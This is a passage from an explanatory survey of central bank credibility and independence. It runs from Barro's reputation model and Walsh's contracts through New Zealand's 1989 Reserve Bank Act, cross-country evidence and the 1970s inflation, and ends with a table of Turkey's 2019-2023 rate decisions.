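The table applies Barro's equations to a 20-year term, with a = 1 and b = 6 as before, a discount factor of 0.8, and an initial estimate of a one in ten chance that the policymaker is committed. It assumes inflation has been zero in every earlier year.

| Year | Estimate that he is committed | Chance that an uncommitted policymaker delivers zero | Inflation people expect |
|---|---|---|---|
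| 1 to 15 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 16 | 10% | 62% | 2.1% |
| 17 | 15% | 56% | 2.25% |
| 18 | 24% | 50% | 2.25% |
| 19 | 39% | 38% | 2.25% |
| 20 | 63% | 0% | 2.25% |

A little uncertainty about whether a policymaker is committed to stable prices can restore most of the stability lost when everyone knows when his term will end. If the public initially sees a 10 per cent chance that he is committed, even an uncommitted policymaker keeps prices stable for fifteen years. If it sees a 1 per cent chance, he still does so for the first ten years. If it is certain that he is uncommitted, inflation is 6 per cent from the start.

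Reputation does not restore everything. From year 16 the committed policymaker delivers zero inflation to people who expect more than 2 per cent, which causes a recession and a loss of 13.5 in a typical year. Backus and Driffill likewise used doubt about a government's intentions to explain why attempts to reduce inflation may lead to recession.

Barro was puzzled that keeping inflation low does so little to reduce expected inflation. Between years 17 and 20 in his model, people's estimate of the probability that the policymaker is committed rises from 15 to 63 per cent, yet they still expect 2.25 per cent inflation. An uncommitted policymaker becomes more likely to cheat as the end approaches, which exactly offsets the growing trust. Barro tried a more complicated cost formula and still found no tendency for expected inflation to fall.

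Society also does better if the policymaker turns out to have been uncommitted. In year 20 his surprise brings a gain of 4.5, while a committed policymaker in the same position causes a loss of 13.5. This does not justify appointing uncommitted people, because both kinds of policymaker do better when people think commitment is common, which makes the years of full trust last longer.

Barro's model also bears on how economists test rational expectations. In it, people may overestimate inflation slightly for several years and then badly underestimate it once. An economist who looked only at the years of small errors would conclude that people were forecasting irrationally, even though they were allowing for a large surprise that had not yet come.

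*Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime* (Backus and Driffill, 1985) models a government that is also unsure about the public, and each side learns about the other. Barro objected that millions of separate households cannot bluff a government in this way. A single trade union bargaining for the whole country might, but it could also take into account the effects that separate workers ignore, so it is unclear why the natural rate would then be too high.

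Barro also thought it a weakness of his approach that so much depends on policymakers' personal traits, and he would have preferred an explanation based on institutions. Other economists used the differences between policymakers to ask whom a government should appoint to run its central bank.

### Sustainable plans

Chari and Kehoe (1990), in *Sustainable Plans*, generalized the theory of reputation. Earlier models often read as if the public acted as one body and decided to punish the government. Chari and Kehoe's households are too small to affect policy and do not try to. They forecast what the government will do from what it has done so far and save accordingly, so when they seem to be punishing it, they are only responding to the worse policy they expect.

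A plan is sustainable, in their sense, if at every date the government would choose to continue with it and households would choose to go along. This must hold whatever has happened before, even if the government has already broken its word. The requirement rules out empty threats, because people cannot deter a government by promising a reaction they would not choose when the time came.

Chari and Kehoe applied this to a version of Fischer's capital tax that the government sets anew each period, indefinitely. In their numerical example, households start each period with 10 units of goods, which double to 20 if saved, and the government needs 25. Under the best plan, the government taxes away half of the 20. Households keep 10, as much as they would have had without saving, so they are just willing to save everything. The government collects 10 from capital and 15 from wages. But once households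 have saved, it could seize all 20 and take only 5 from wages. If households expect that, they save nothing, and the whole 25 has to come from wages.

A plan is sustainable if it meets two conditions. First, the government must do at least as well by continuing with the plan as it would by taking the largest possible gain today and having households save nothing from then on. Because that is the worst outcome that could follow, a plan that fails this test would also fail if households reacted less severely. Second, households must be willing to follow the plan if they are sure the government will carry it out.

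If the government is patient enough, even the best plan passes the test. In the example, a discount factor of 0.1 is enough. Below 0.1, the only sustainable outcome is the bad one, in which nobody saves. Some plans fail no matter how patient the government is, such as a plan to seize all capital and set the wage tax so high that a lower rate would raise more money. Chari and Kehoe find that if the game has a known last period, only the bad outcome is sustainable.

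### Too many possible outcomes

Chari and Kehoe's method identifies which outcomes can last but does not predict which one will happen. In their example, once the discount factor reaches 0.48, every level of welfare between the worst and the best is sustainable. Likewise, in Barro and Gordon's model, with q = 0.5 and one period of lost trust, any inflation rate from 2 to 6 per cent can persist. The bank has reason to deliver whichever of these rates people hold it to, whether 2 per cent or 5. Barro (1984), in *Rules versus Discretion*, wrote of the "bootstrap character" of such outcomes, because the beliefs are self-fulfilling.

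Barro and Gordon got round this by letting the bank announce an inflation rate at the start. They assumed, but did not derive, that people would adopt that rate as their standard as long as the bank would have reason to keep to it. The bank then announces the best such rate. Announcements are therefore useful even when nobody believes a bare promise, because people can use them to choose which of several believable promises to hold the bank to. An announcement does not settle how long distrust should last after a breach, and Barro and Gordon said they had no satisfactory answer to that question.

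Uncertainty about the policymaker's type can narrow the possible outcomes to one, as in Barro's 1986 model. The result then depends on how likely people think the policymaker is to be committed, which is hard to measure. So these models give good reason to think a government can keep its word without a law compelling it, but they are much less useful for predicting a particular country's inflation.

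### Taylor's doubt

Taylor had a more basic objection to using the theory to explain high inflation. Societies have solved other time inconsistency problems, for example by keeping their patent laws in place. In Barro and Gordon's model, the advantage of zero inflation is as obvious to everyone as the case for patents is in real life, so Taylor found it difficult to see why people in that world would not adopt a zero-inflation policy.

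Kydland and Prescott had in effect offered one answer in 1977, when they contrasted patents with inflation, where the problem was "not generally recognized". That is plausible as history, but it does not help Barro and Gordon much, because everyone in their model understands the problem perfectly. If governments allowed inflation out of ignorance, their model is the wrong one to use.

Barro dealt with the same point in 1984 without mentioning Taylor. He accepted that patents and inflation have the same structure, but argued that governments bind themselves differently in different fields. Patent rights rest on formal law, which is hard to change, but a law is not always enough. In 1933 the Gold Standard Act failed to protect Americans who held gold or contracts payable in it. In many fields, including the repayment of government debt, people rely on reputation instead, and Barro suggested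 that formal rules may often cost too much to set up and enforce.

Barro did not estimate these costs, so this is only a possible answer. His discussion of emergencies suggests why a rule for money might be harder to enforce than a patent law. A patent lasts for a stated number of years, and anyone can check whether the government has honoured it. A good monetary rule might allow high inflation in a war, but officials who had broken the rule without such a reason would be inclined to blame an emergency. Barro therefore favoured simple rules, with exceptions only for well-defined events such as major wars.

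He also accepted part of the reasoning behind Taylor's question. Economists who say that a country has chosen inferior institutions need to explain that choice, just as they explain the country's inflation under those institutions. Barro doubted that the explanation was a shortage of advice from economists.

Taylor also noticed that reputation weakens the theory as an explanation of high inflation. The longer people withhold trust after a breach, the closer inflation comes to zero, and with q = 0.8, two periods of lost trust are enough to bring it to zero. Anyone who uses the model to explain the inflation of the 1970s must also explain why reputation did so little to restrain it.

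Two decades later, Stokey thought that many of the biggest policy mistakes come from incompetence or pressure from interest groups rather than from time inconsistency, and mentioned the inflation of the 1970s as a possible case. If that is right, reputation offers less protection, because it restrains only officials who understand what they stand to lose. Stokey's remedy, which is closer to Friedman's, is a rule that is hard to change, so it limits the damage even when officials are misguided, greedy or short-sighted.

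## 1985 to 1997: appointing a central banker with different incentives

A rule that is hard to change restrains even good officials, which matters most when the economy suffers an unexpected shock, such as a failed harvest or a jump in the price of imported oil. If the rule requires zero inflation, the central bank must let output and jobs absorb the whole shock. Between 1985 and 1997, economists looked for ways to remove the inflation bias while leaving the bank free to respond to such shocks. They proposed delegation, which means giving the decision to someone whose aims or incentives differ from the government's.

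### The cost of a fixed rule

Suppose that people agree on wages, then a shock hits the economy, and then the central bank chooses inflation. Output depends on surprise inflation and on the shock:

y = (π − πᵉ) + e

Here y is output, measured as a percentage above or below its natural level, which is the level that goes with the natural rate of unemployment. As before, π is actual inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation. The shock, e, averages zero, and nobody can foresee it. The loss to society is

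L = π² + w(y − k)²

where k is how far above its natural level society would like output to be, and w is the weight society puts on output relative to inflation.

A central bank that has discretion and shares society's aims sees the shock before it acts, and takes people's expectations as given. It raises inflation until the harm from slightly more inflation equals the benefit of slightly more output, which happens when

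π = w(k − y)

People can work this out, but they do not know what the shock will be. Since output is at its natural level on average, they expect inflation of wk. Putting that expectation back into the equations gives

π = wk − we/(1 + w)

y = e/(1 + w)

The term wk is the inflation bias. The other term, we/(1 + w), is useful. When a bad shock lowers output, the bank allows some extra inflation that people could not have expected, so output falls by less.

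In an invented economy, w is 1, k is 3, and each year brings a shock of either +2 or −2 with equal probability. Under discretion, inflation is 4 per cent and output is 1 per cent below its natural level after a bad shock. After a good shock, inflation is 2 per cent and output is 1 per cent above its natural level. The average loss is 20. A fixed rule of zero inflation removes the bias but lets output rise or fall by the full 2 per cent, and the average loss is 13. The rule does better because the shocks are small. If they were +5 or −5, the average loss would be 34 under the rule and 30.5 under discretion. Viegi derives the same trade-off algebraically in the lecture notes *The Theory of Central Bank Independence* and finds no general answer to which is better.

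### Rogoff's conservative banker

Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed leaving the central bank its discretion but appointing a head who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. He showed that society can gain from appointing such a person, whom economists call a conservative central banker. In the model above, this banker acts on a smaller w than society's, and because people know this, they expect less inflation.

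The table compares the possibilities in the invented economy, where society's w is 1. It measures every loss by society's preferences, even where the banker's differ.

| | Average inflation | Share of the shock that output absorbs | Average loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with society's weight (w = 1) | 3% | 50% | 20 |
| Conservative banker (w = 0.25) | 0.75% | 80% | 12.3 |
| Banker indifferent to output (w = 0) | 0% | 100% | 13 |
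| Best plan if the bank could commit to it | 0% | 50% | 11 |

The conservative banker cuts the inflation bias from 3 per cent to 0.75 per cent, but lets output fall by 1.6 per cent after a bad shock instead of 1 per cent. A banker who did not care about output at all would act exactly as the fixed rule requires, and would do worse than the conservative one.

Rogoff proved that the best banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. Small changes in w, the banker's weight on output, show why. A banker with a w of 1 shares society's weight and already responds to shocks as society would like, so lowering w slightly barely harms stabilisation. Lowering it to 0.9 reduces society's loss by 1.7 through a smaller inflation bias and adds less than 0.01 through worse stabilisation. Raising w from 0 to 0.1 also reduces the loss, because it creates a bias of only 0.3 per cent, which adds 0.09,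 while better stabilisation of output subtracts 0.66. The best w therefore lies between 0 and 1, and in this economy it is about 0.2.

The proposal's weakness is that a conservative banker would let output fall too far after a very large shock. If e were −10, output would fall by 8 per cent under the conservative banker, compared with 5 per cent under one who shared society's aims. A government could keep the power to overrule the banker in an emergency, though this would somewhat reduce the banker's credibility. The government also has to find the right person, which is hard because anyone who wants the job has reason to sound tough on inflation.

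### Walsh's contract and Svensson's target

Rogoff's banker reduces the inflation bias only by responding less to shocks. Carl Walsh's *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) showed how to avoid this trade-off by changing what the banker is paid for. Walsh treated the government as an employer who writes a contract with the head of the central bank, and looked for the contract that would lead the banker to choose the best policy. In the standard one-period model, the banker should share society's aims but also pay the same penalty for each point of inflation.

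In the model here, the right penalty is 2wk per point. With a w of 1 and a k of 3, that is 6 per point, in the same units as the loss. When average inflation is zero and output is at its natural level, one more point of surprise inflation brings society a benefit at the rate of 2wk, so the penalty exactly cancels the temptation. The bank then chooses

π = −we/(1 + w)

The bias is gone, but the response to shocks is unchanged. Inflation is 1 per cent after a bad shock, prices fall by 1 per cent after a good one, and the average loss is 11, the lowest in the table.

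The penalty does not distort the bank's response to shocks because it is the same after every shock. If people still expected 3 per cent inflation, the penalty would lower inflation by 1.5 points whatever the shock. People would then expect less inflation, which would lower it further, until the whole 3 points had gone. The government does not need to know what the shock was, and Walsh found that the contract works even if the bank has private information about the economy.

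The contract depends on the banker's preferences. If the government set a penalty of 6 for the conservative banker in the table, prices would fall by 2.25 per cent a year on average, because that banker needs a penalty of only 1.5. Even with the smaller penalty, output would absorb 80 per cent of each shock. In *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995), Walsh warned that a contract based on inflation alone gives the best result only if the bank weighs inflation against unemployment as society does.

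Governments rarely pay officials by formula, but they can set targets. Svensson (1997), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, showed that an inflation target can do the same work as Walsh's penalty if it equals the best inflation rate less the bias. Here the best rate is zero and the bias is 3, so the target is −3 per cent. A bank with this target minimises (π + 3)² instead of π², and

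(π + 3)² = π² + 6π + 9

The 6π term is Walsh's penalty of 6 per point of inflation, and the 9 is a constant that affects no decision. The bank still wants more output, so it overshoots its inflation target by 3 points on average, which brings average inflation to zero. Svensson concluded that this bank does better than Rogoff's because it does not make output more variable.

A government might have trouble explaining such a target to voters, because it would be asking the central bank for falling prices it did not want and expecting the bank to miss by 3 points a year. The targets that governments adopted in the 1990s were close to the inflation they wanted. If their central banks were as tempted as the one in the model, these targets alone would not have removed the bias.

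The simplicity of the fixed penalty also depends on the temptation being the same every year. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, assumed that wage setters learn something about the coming shock before they sign contracts. If everyone in the invented economy foresees a shock of −1, they expect the bank to respond to it, and the bias that year is 4 instead of 3. A penalty of 6 then leaves one point of inflation, which does nothing for output because people have already built it into wages. A conservative banker would allow less of this inflation. Herrendorf and Lockwood found that appointing one can therefore be worthwhile even alongside a contract or a target, if the government cannot adjust these for every circumstance.

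The temptation also varies if a recession tends to carry over into the following year, because a bank that starts with low output has more to gain from surprise inflation. In Bilbiie's model of this case, in *Deus ex machina* (2006), the best penalty changes with the previous year's output. The government would have to recalculate the penalty every year, which would give it regular opportunities to weaken the contract.

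### McCallum's objection

Contracts and targets both depend on the government to enforce them. Bennett McCallum questioned whether it would in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), arguing that a contract only moves the motive for breaking a promise from the bank to the government.

The invented economy shows why a government might not enforce Walsh's contract. Suppose the contract is in force, people have set wages expecting zero inflation, and there is no shock this year. If the government enforces the contract, inflation is zero, output is at its natural level and society's loss is 9. If it cancels the penalty, the bank raises inflation to 1.5 per cent, output rises 1.5 per cent above its natural level, and the loss falls to 4.5, so a benevolent government would cancel the penalty. People who foresaw this would expect 3 per cent inflation from the start, and the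 loss would be 18, the same as without a contract.

McCallum also denied that the bias was inevitable. He pointed out that how much money a central bank creates on average has no necessary connection with how it responds to booms and slumps. The bank could leave wk out of the formula for inflation under discretion and keep the rest. This is correct as arithmetic but, like his similar argument in 2004, it does not explain why the bank would pass up a gain of 4.5 every year.

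Walsh replied to the enforcement problem in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms*. He argued that a government that cannot commit to low inflation may still be able to commit to a contract, because institutions are generally harder to change than policies. A constitution may require a large majority for the change, and even a duty to announce it publicly can make it politically damaging. He also suggested replacing the penalty with a rule requiring the banker's dismissal if inflation exceeds a certain level. A government might secretly welcome the surprise inflation, but it would still have reason to dismiss the banker, because it can easily find another and will soon want people to believe in low inflation again.

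Delay also helps, as Kydland and Prescott recognized when they suggested that new rules take effect only after two years. If people renegotiate wages every year, they will have allowed for a new rule before it takes effect, and the government will gain nothing from the change. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, made a broader case against McCallum by showing how political institutions can slow the rewriting of a contract, reduce what a government gains from it, or prevent it altogether. They argued that Western democracies can therefore delegate credibly.

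A finite loss from changing the contract can still reduce the inflation bias, though a smaller loss leaves more of the bias in place. In the invented economy, the government gains 4.5 by cancelling the full penalty, so it will keep the penalty if changing the contract brings a loss above 4.5. A loss of only 2 is too small to protect the full penalty, but it will protect a milder one of 4 per point, which holds average inflation at 1 per cent instead of 3.

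These figures assume that any change, however small, costs the full amount, as an act of parliament might. If a small change cost almost nothing, the government would always make one. Other models are less favourable to the contract. In 1997 Henrik Jensen formalised McCallum's argument in a model where the government decides in each period whether to enforce the contract. According to Bilbiie, Jensen's analysis implies that the government will not enforce the best contract. Bilbiie also argues that a government unable to commit would not choose that contract in the first place, and that the cost of revising it solves the problem only if the government is infinitely averse to changing it. He takes this as an argument for central bank independence and for building a reputation. But a legislature can also repeal the law that makes a bank independent, so much the same objection applies to independence.

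How well a law protects the bank also depends on how a government would break its promise. Slow procedures make it hard to repeal a law that allows a governor to be dismissed, but they don't make a finance minister dismiss one who has missed the target.

### New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act

The closest real arrangement to Walsh's contract was already in force in New Zealand when he published his proposal. Parliament passed a new law for the country's central bank, the Reserve Bank, in 1989, and it took effect in February 1990.

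Inflation in New Zealand ran at between 10 and 20 per cent a year for much of the 1970s and 1980s. *Transparent Monetary Policy* (Haworth, Kostanyan and Laxton, 2019) describes successive governments that promised low inflation but would not accept the short-term downsides of achieving it. Don Brash, who became governor of the central bank in 1988, said in a speech, *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation* (Brash, 2008), that the bank had privately warned the finance minister throughout 1981 that inflationary pressure was building. The minister, who was also prime minister, faced an election late that year and did not want to risk losing it by tightening policy.

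A Labour government took office in 1984 and told the bank to concentrate on inflation, though by law the minister still held all power over monetary policy. By March 1988 inflation was falling into single figures, and the finance minister, Roger Douglas, worried that people would expect the bank to ease off and settle for 5 to 7 per cent. On 1 April he said in a television interview that he was thinking of inflation "around 0, or 0 to 1%". Meanwhile, officials were designing a new law, and two of the bank's senior staff consulted central bankers and academic economists abroad.

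The 1989 act gave the bank one main task, keeping the general level of prices stable. The old law had also listed growth, trade and full employment. The new one required the governor and the finance minister to sign a public document, the policy targets agreement, that defined price stability in numbers. They agreed that the governor would bring inflation to between 0 and 2 per cent by the end of 1992. Brash explains that the range was centred on 1 per cent because the consumer price index was thought to overstate inflation by that much, and that it allowed one percentage point either way for error.

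The governor alone was responsible for meeting the target, whereas a committee sets policy in the United States. He could choose how to meet it, but he had to publish his reasoning at least every six months and could lose his job if he failed. The minister could override the agreement, but only in public. In *Recent Central-Bank Reforms*, Walsh compares the agreement to an employment contract between the government and the governor.

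The agreement also allowed the bank to miss the target after a change in world prices for the country's exports or imports, a change in sales taxes or government levies, a natural disaster, or a disease that killed much of the country's livestock. These are all supply shocks, which force a central bank to choose between steadier prices and steadier output. The bank does not face that choice when a slump in spending lowers both inflation and output, because easing policy raises both.

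Haworth and colleagues call the design the Barro-Gordon solution and describe it as hiring a central banker who dislikes inflation. That description fits Rogoff's proposal better than anything in Barro and Gordon's papers. The threat of dismissal is closer to Walsh's view that a governor's incentives matter as well as his preferences. Walsh also gave a reason for involving the minister in setting the target. In his analysis, a conservative banker who could choose her own goals would hand policy to someone even more conservative, and would end up giving no weight to unemployment, however much the public cared about it.

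After an election in late 1990, when many people wanted a lower exchange rate, New Zealand's government renegotiated the deadline for reaching the inflation target, moving it from the end of 1992 to the end of 1993. The delay made no difference, because inflation was below 2 per cent by the end of 1991. Walsh (1995), in *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?*, argued that the act came close to the best possible dismissal rule, but that the scope for renegotiation gave governments a reason to set the limit on inflation too high. He expected the act to reduce the inflation bias without eliminating it.

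The threat of dismissal was first tested in 1995. The bank forecast that consumer price inflation would exceed 3 per cent that year, but argued that its own measure of underlying inflation would peak at 1.9 per cent, just inside the target range. Walsh took this as a sign that a bank could get round even carefully drafted rules of accountability. Inflation went above 2 per cent in the mid-1990s, the government and the bank widened the target to 0 to 3 per cent in 1996, and Brash remained governor until 2002. But this was not the failure McCallum had predicted, in which a government spares a banker because it likes the extra inflation. By Brash's account, policy was very tight in 1996, an election year, and no minister or government member of parliament criticised him for it in his fourteen years as governor.

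New Zealand's law was also unusually easy to change. The country's parliament has a single chamber, so a cabinet could pass a measure with little risk of delay, which Brash lists among the reform's advantages. A later cabinet could have repealed the act just as quickly. Publicity and support from both main parties therefore protected the act more than slow procedure did.

The Maastricht Treaty took the opposite approach for the planned European Central Bank. It forbade the bank to take instructions from governments and gave board members non-renewable eight-year terms. Giordani and Spagnolo cite the bank as an example of credible delegation. But the treaty did not define price stability in numbers or provide for dismissing anyone who failed to achieve it. Walsh also saw nothing in it to ensure that the bank would weigh inflation against unemployment as the public did.

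## 1990 to 2026: what central bank independence has achieved

New Zealand's act and the Maastricht Treaty came early in a wave of similar laws. During the 1990s, governments in western Europe, Latin America and the former communist countries gave their central banks more control over interest rates and limited their own power to borrow from those banks. Davide Romelli's *Trends in Central Bank Independence* (2024) counts 370 reforms of central bank design across 155 countries between 1923 and 2023. Reform slowed after the 2008 financial crisis but picked up again from 2016.

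### Measuring independence

Most researchers measure independence with an index that Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti devised in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They read the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 and scored 16 features of each law from 0 to 1. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, and a term of four years scores 0.25. A law that lets the government dismiss the governor at will scores 0 on dismissal. Other features include who decides monetary policy and whether price stability is the bank's main goal. Limits on lending to the government carry half the total weight, because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can make the bank create money.

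Ana Carolina Garriga later applied the same method to 182 countries for 1970 to 2012. Romelli's index adds features to the original, such as who controls the bank's budget and what it must report to the public.

Indices of this kind measure legal independence, which may differ from independence in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti therefore also counted how often the governor changed, which ranged from about once in thirty years in Iceland to almost once a year in Argentina. They reasoned that if governors last less than four or five years on average, they are probably being replaced when the government changes. Among industrial countries, inflation was lower where the central bank had more legal independence. Among developing countries, the legal index did not predict inflation, but inflation was higher where governors changed more often.

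Turnover is an imperfect measure too. A governor who always does what the finance minister wants may keep the job for decades, and a government may dismiss a governor because inflation is already high.

### Independence and inflation across countries

The best-known evidence for independence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), in which Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers studied 16 rich countries. They averaged two earlier indices of independence and compared the result with each country's economic record from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year in West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and 7.6 and 8.5 per cent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Alesina and Summers found no relation between independence and growth, unemployment or the variability of either.

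The finding about variability fits poorly with Rogoff's theory, in which a conservative banker keeps inflation low by letting output absorb more of each shock. One possible reason is that independent banks cause fewer shocks themselves, for instance by not stimulating the economy before elections. Another is that the indices do not measure conservatism, so a bank can score as independent and still care about employment as much as the public does.

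Sixteen countries is a small sample, and they differ in more than their central bank laws. Adam Posen, in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), argued that both independence and low inflation come from a powerful lobby against inflation, above all in the financial sector. He estimated the lobby's strength from features such as whether banks could also deal in securities and whether the country was a federation. When he controlled for it, independence no longer helped to predict inflation. These features measure what bankers want only indirectly, but Posen's explanation fits West Germany, where memories of hyperinflation had made voters hostile to inflation regardless of the law.

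Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron reached a similar result with a larger sample in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?* (1997). They compared average inflation from 1973 to 1994 in about 60 countries. Countries that imported more had lower inflation, while those with political instability or a history of inflation had higher inflation. After accounting for these factors, they found that central bank independence made no clear difference.

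A better test follows the same countries over time, since a country's culture and geography change little when it passes a new law. In *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and two colleagues expected reform to do little either where politicians could ignore the law or where courts and legislatures already restrained them. As they expected, inflation fell most after reform in the countries between these extremes. Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020), in *More Effective than We Thought*, studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that greater legal independence went with lower inflation, especially in the more democratic ones.

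These studies still cannot fully separate the effect of an independence law from the effect of what led to it, because a government that passes such a law has usually also decided to reduce inflation. Inflation also fell almost everywhere in the 1990s, including in countries that changed their central bank laws little. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined the results of 59 studies in a 2010 review and found signs that journals had favoured studies with strong results. After correcting for this, they still found that independence reduces inflation. But in a separate study of more than 100 countries that year, they found no significant effect in most of them. On this evidence, independence probably reduces inflation, but by much less than the comparison of 16 countries suggests.

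### The Bank of England in 1997

Britain's reform was closer to an experiment. On 6 May 1997, five days after Labour won a general election, the new finance minister, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would in future set interest rates. Few people had expected this. The government kept the power to choose the inflation target, so the main change was who would pursue it.

British investors could buy ordinary government bonds, which pay fixed sums, or indexed bonds, whose payments rise with prices. The gap between their yields roughly measures the inflation investors expect, plus some compensation for the risk of being wrong. Mark Spiegel of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that the gap on long-dated bonds fell by about half a percentage point after the announcement.

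Brown also raised interest rates by a quarter of a point on the same day, but such a small change should barely affect expected inflation ten or twenty years ahead. The fall in expected inflation is therefore good evidence that investors had expected politicians to miss their own target. It could also reflect what investors learned about the new government, since a party willing to give up control of interest rates might be cautious in other ways.

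The effect seems to have lasted. In *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?* (2010), Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson studied how bond prices moved on days when governments published economic news. Before 1997, surprising news changed the inflation that British investors expected many years ahead, as if they doubted the long-run goal. After 1997, such news had almost no effect on those long-run expectations.

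### Why inflation rose in the 1970s

How much independence can achieve depends on why governments allowed high inflation. If officials understood the economy but gave in to the temptation to surprise people with inflation, handing monetary policy to an independent central bank removes the cause. But if they misunderstood the economy, the bank may make the same mistake.

Peter Ireland's *Does the Time-Consistency Problem Explain the Behavior of Inflation in the United States?* (1999) tested Barro and Gordon's model of the temptation to inflate, using US data from 1960 to 1997. In the model, a higher natural rate of unemployment brings a larger inflation bias, so inflation and unemployment should rise and fall together over long periods. Both rose during the 1970s and fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and Ireland found this long-run pattern consistent with the model. The model's predictions about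 quarter-to-quarter movements failed.

The long-run pattern is weak evidence for temptation, because honest mistakes would produce it too. Suppose the natural rate of unemployment rises from 4 to 6 per cent and the central bank does not notice. It sees unemployment of 6 per cent, concludes that the economy has room to grow, and keeps interest rates low. Inflation then rises along with unemployment, even though the central bank was not trying to create surprise inflation.

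Athanasios Orphanides argued in *The Quest for Prosperity without Inflation* (2003) that this is roughly what happened. He collected the estimates that American officials had at the time. Productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, but officials took years to recognise this and kept overestimating how much the economy could produce. In 1975 they thought output was more than 10 per cent below its potential, but later estimates of the shortfall were much smaller. Judged by the original estimates, the Federal Reserve's interest rates look close to those a sensible modern rule would have produced. John Taylor, who devised the rule, replied that serious economists of the period did not believe the official estimates of potential output.

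In *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy* (2002), Christina and David Romer concluded from minutes, speeches and official reports that policymakers in the 1960s believed higher inflation could permanently lower unemployment. By the early 1970s officials had given up that idea, but many now thought that a slump would hardly reduce inflation. In 1972 Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve's chairman, defended the wage and price controls that President Nixon had imposed the year before, saying that market forces had lost some of their old influence over wages and prices.

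The controls failed, and inflation averaged more than 11 per cent in 1974. According to *The Cycle of Rules and Discretion in Economic Policy*, an essay in National Affairs, the Federal Reserve repeatedly tightened policy sharply enough to cause a downturn, then eased before inflation had come down for good. The Fed could have done this because it thought recessions were useless against inflation, or because it was under pressure from a president.

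White House tapes record Nixon urging Burns to expand the economy before the 1972 election. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel used records of presidents' contacts with Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016 to study such pressure. He estimated that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by several per cent without raising output. Burns said in 1979 that the Federal Reserve had had the power to stop the inflation but had been caught up in the political currents of the time.

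Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979 and made reducing inflation the priority. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler (2000) estimated that before Volcker, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by only about 0.8 points for each extra point of expected inflation, so borrowing became cheaper in real terms as inflation rose. From Volcker on, they estimated, it raised rates by about 2 points. The law governing the bank's independence was much the same before and after his appointment, so the law alone cannot explain either the inflation or its end.

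Mistaken beliefs and presidential pressure therefore explain the American inflation better than the temptation in the 1977 model, as Stokey suspected they might. But beliefs and temptation are hard to separate entirely, because a government facing an election has reason to prefer economists who say that expansion is safe.

### Blinder's objection

The economist Alan Blinder, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve from 1994 to 1996, thought the theory of inflation bias described a temptation central bankers do not have. In *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998), he reported that he never saw his Fed colleagues try to push unemployment below the natural rate through surprise inflation. They aimed for the natural rate itself. In models of delegation, this means that k, the amount by which the bank wants output to exceed its natural level, is zero. The inflation bias is then also zero,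 and the bank needs no contract to remove it.

One reply is that Blinder was looking at a country that had already applied the remedy. By 1994 the Federal Reserve had spent fifteen years reducing inflation, and presidents and senators had been choosing governors with that record in mind. His testimony is good evidence about the people whom governments appoint to independent banks, but not about what elected politicians would do with the same powers. A New Zealand minister's decision to put off tightening before the 1981 election suggests that some would give in.

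Cukierman offered another reply, which accepts that the bank aims for the natural rate. Suppose the bank dislikes recessions but does not mind booms. Output, y, is again π − πᵉ + e, and the shock, e, is equally likely to be +2 or −2. The bank's loss is π² if output is above its natural level and π² + y² if output is below it.

After a good shock, the bank has no reason to create inflation, so it chooses zero. After a bad one, it allows some inflation to soften the recession, and the best amount is (πᵉ + 2)/2. People who know this expect the average of the two:

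πᵉ = ½ × 0 + ½ × (πᵉ + 2)/2

In the solution, expected inflation is two thirds of 1 per cent. Actual inflation is 1.33 per cent after a bad shock and zero after a good one, while average output is at its natural level. So the economy has an inflation bias even though the bank never wants output above that level. Larger shocks would increase the bias. Cukierman and Stefan Gerlach found some support for this in data from rich countries, where more variable output tended to go with higher inflation.

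Blinder's point still counts against the original model, in which the inflation bias comes from wanting too much output. It also suggests looking for the temptation among the politicians who appoint central bankers and can remove them.

### Turkey, 2019 to 2023

Turkey shows what can happen when a president uses the power to replace central bank governors. A 2001 law made the country's central bank independent in setting interest rates, and inflation fell from above 50 per cent to single figures within a few years. In July 2018 a decree gave President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan the power to appoint the governor directly. He dismissed three governors in less than two years.

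| Date | What happened | Policy interest rate | Inflation over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Erdoğan dismisses Murat Çetinkaya; Murat Uysal takes over and cuts | 24% to 19.75% | 16.7% |
| November 2020 | Erdoğan dismisses Uysal; Naci Ağbal takes over and raises | 10.25% to 15% | 14.0% |
| March 2021 | Ağbal raises again; Erdoğan replaces him two days later with Şahap Kavcıoğlu | 17% to 19% | 16.2% |
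| December 2021 | Kavcıoğlu makes his fourth cut in four months | 15% to 14% | 36.1% |
| October 2022 | Kavcıoğlu cuts again as inflation peaks | 12% to 10.5% | 85.5% |
| June 2023 | After winning re-election, Erdoğan appoints Hafize Gaye Erkan, who raises | 8.5% to 15% | 38.2% |
| December 2023 | Erkan continues to raise | 40% to 42.5% | 64.8% |

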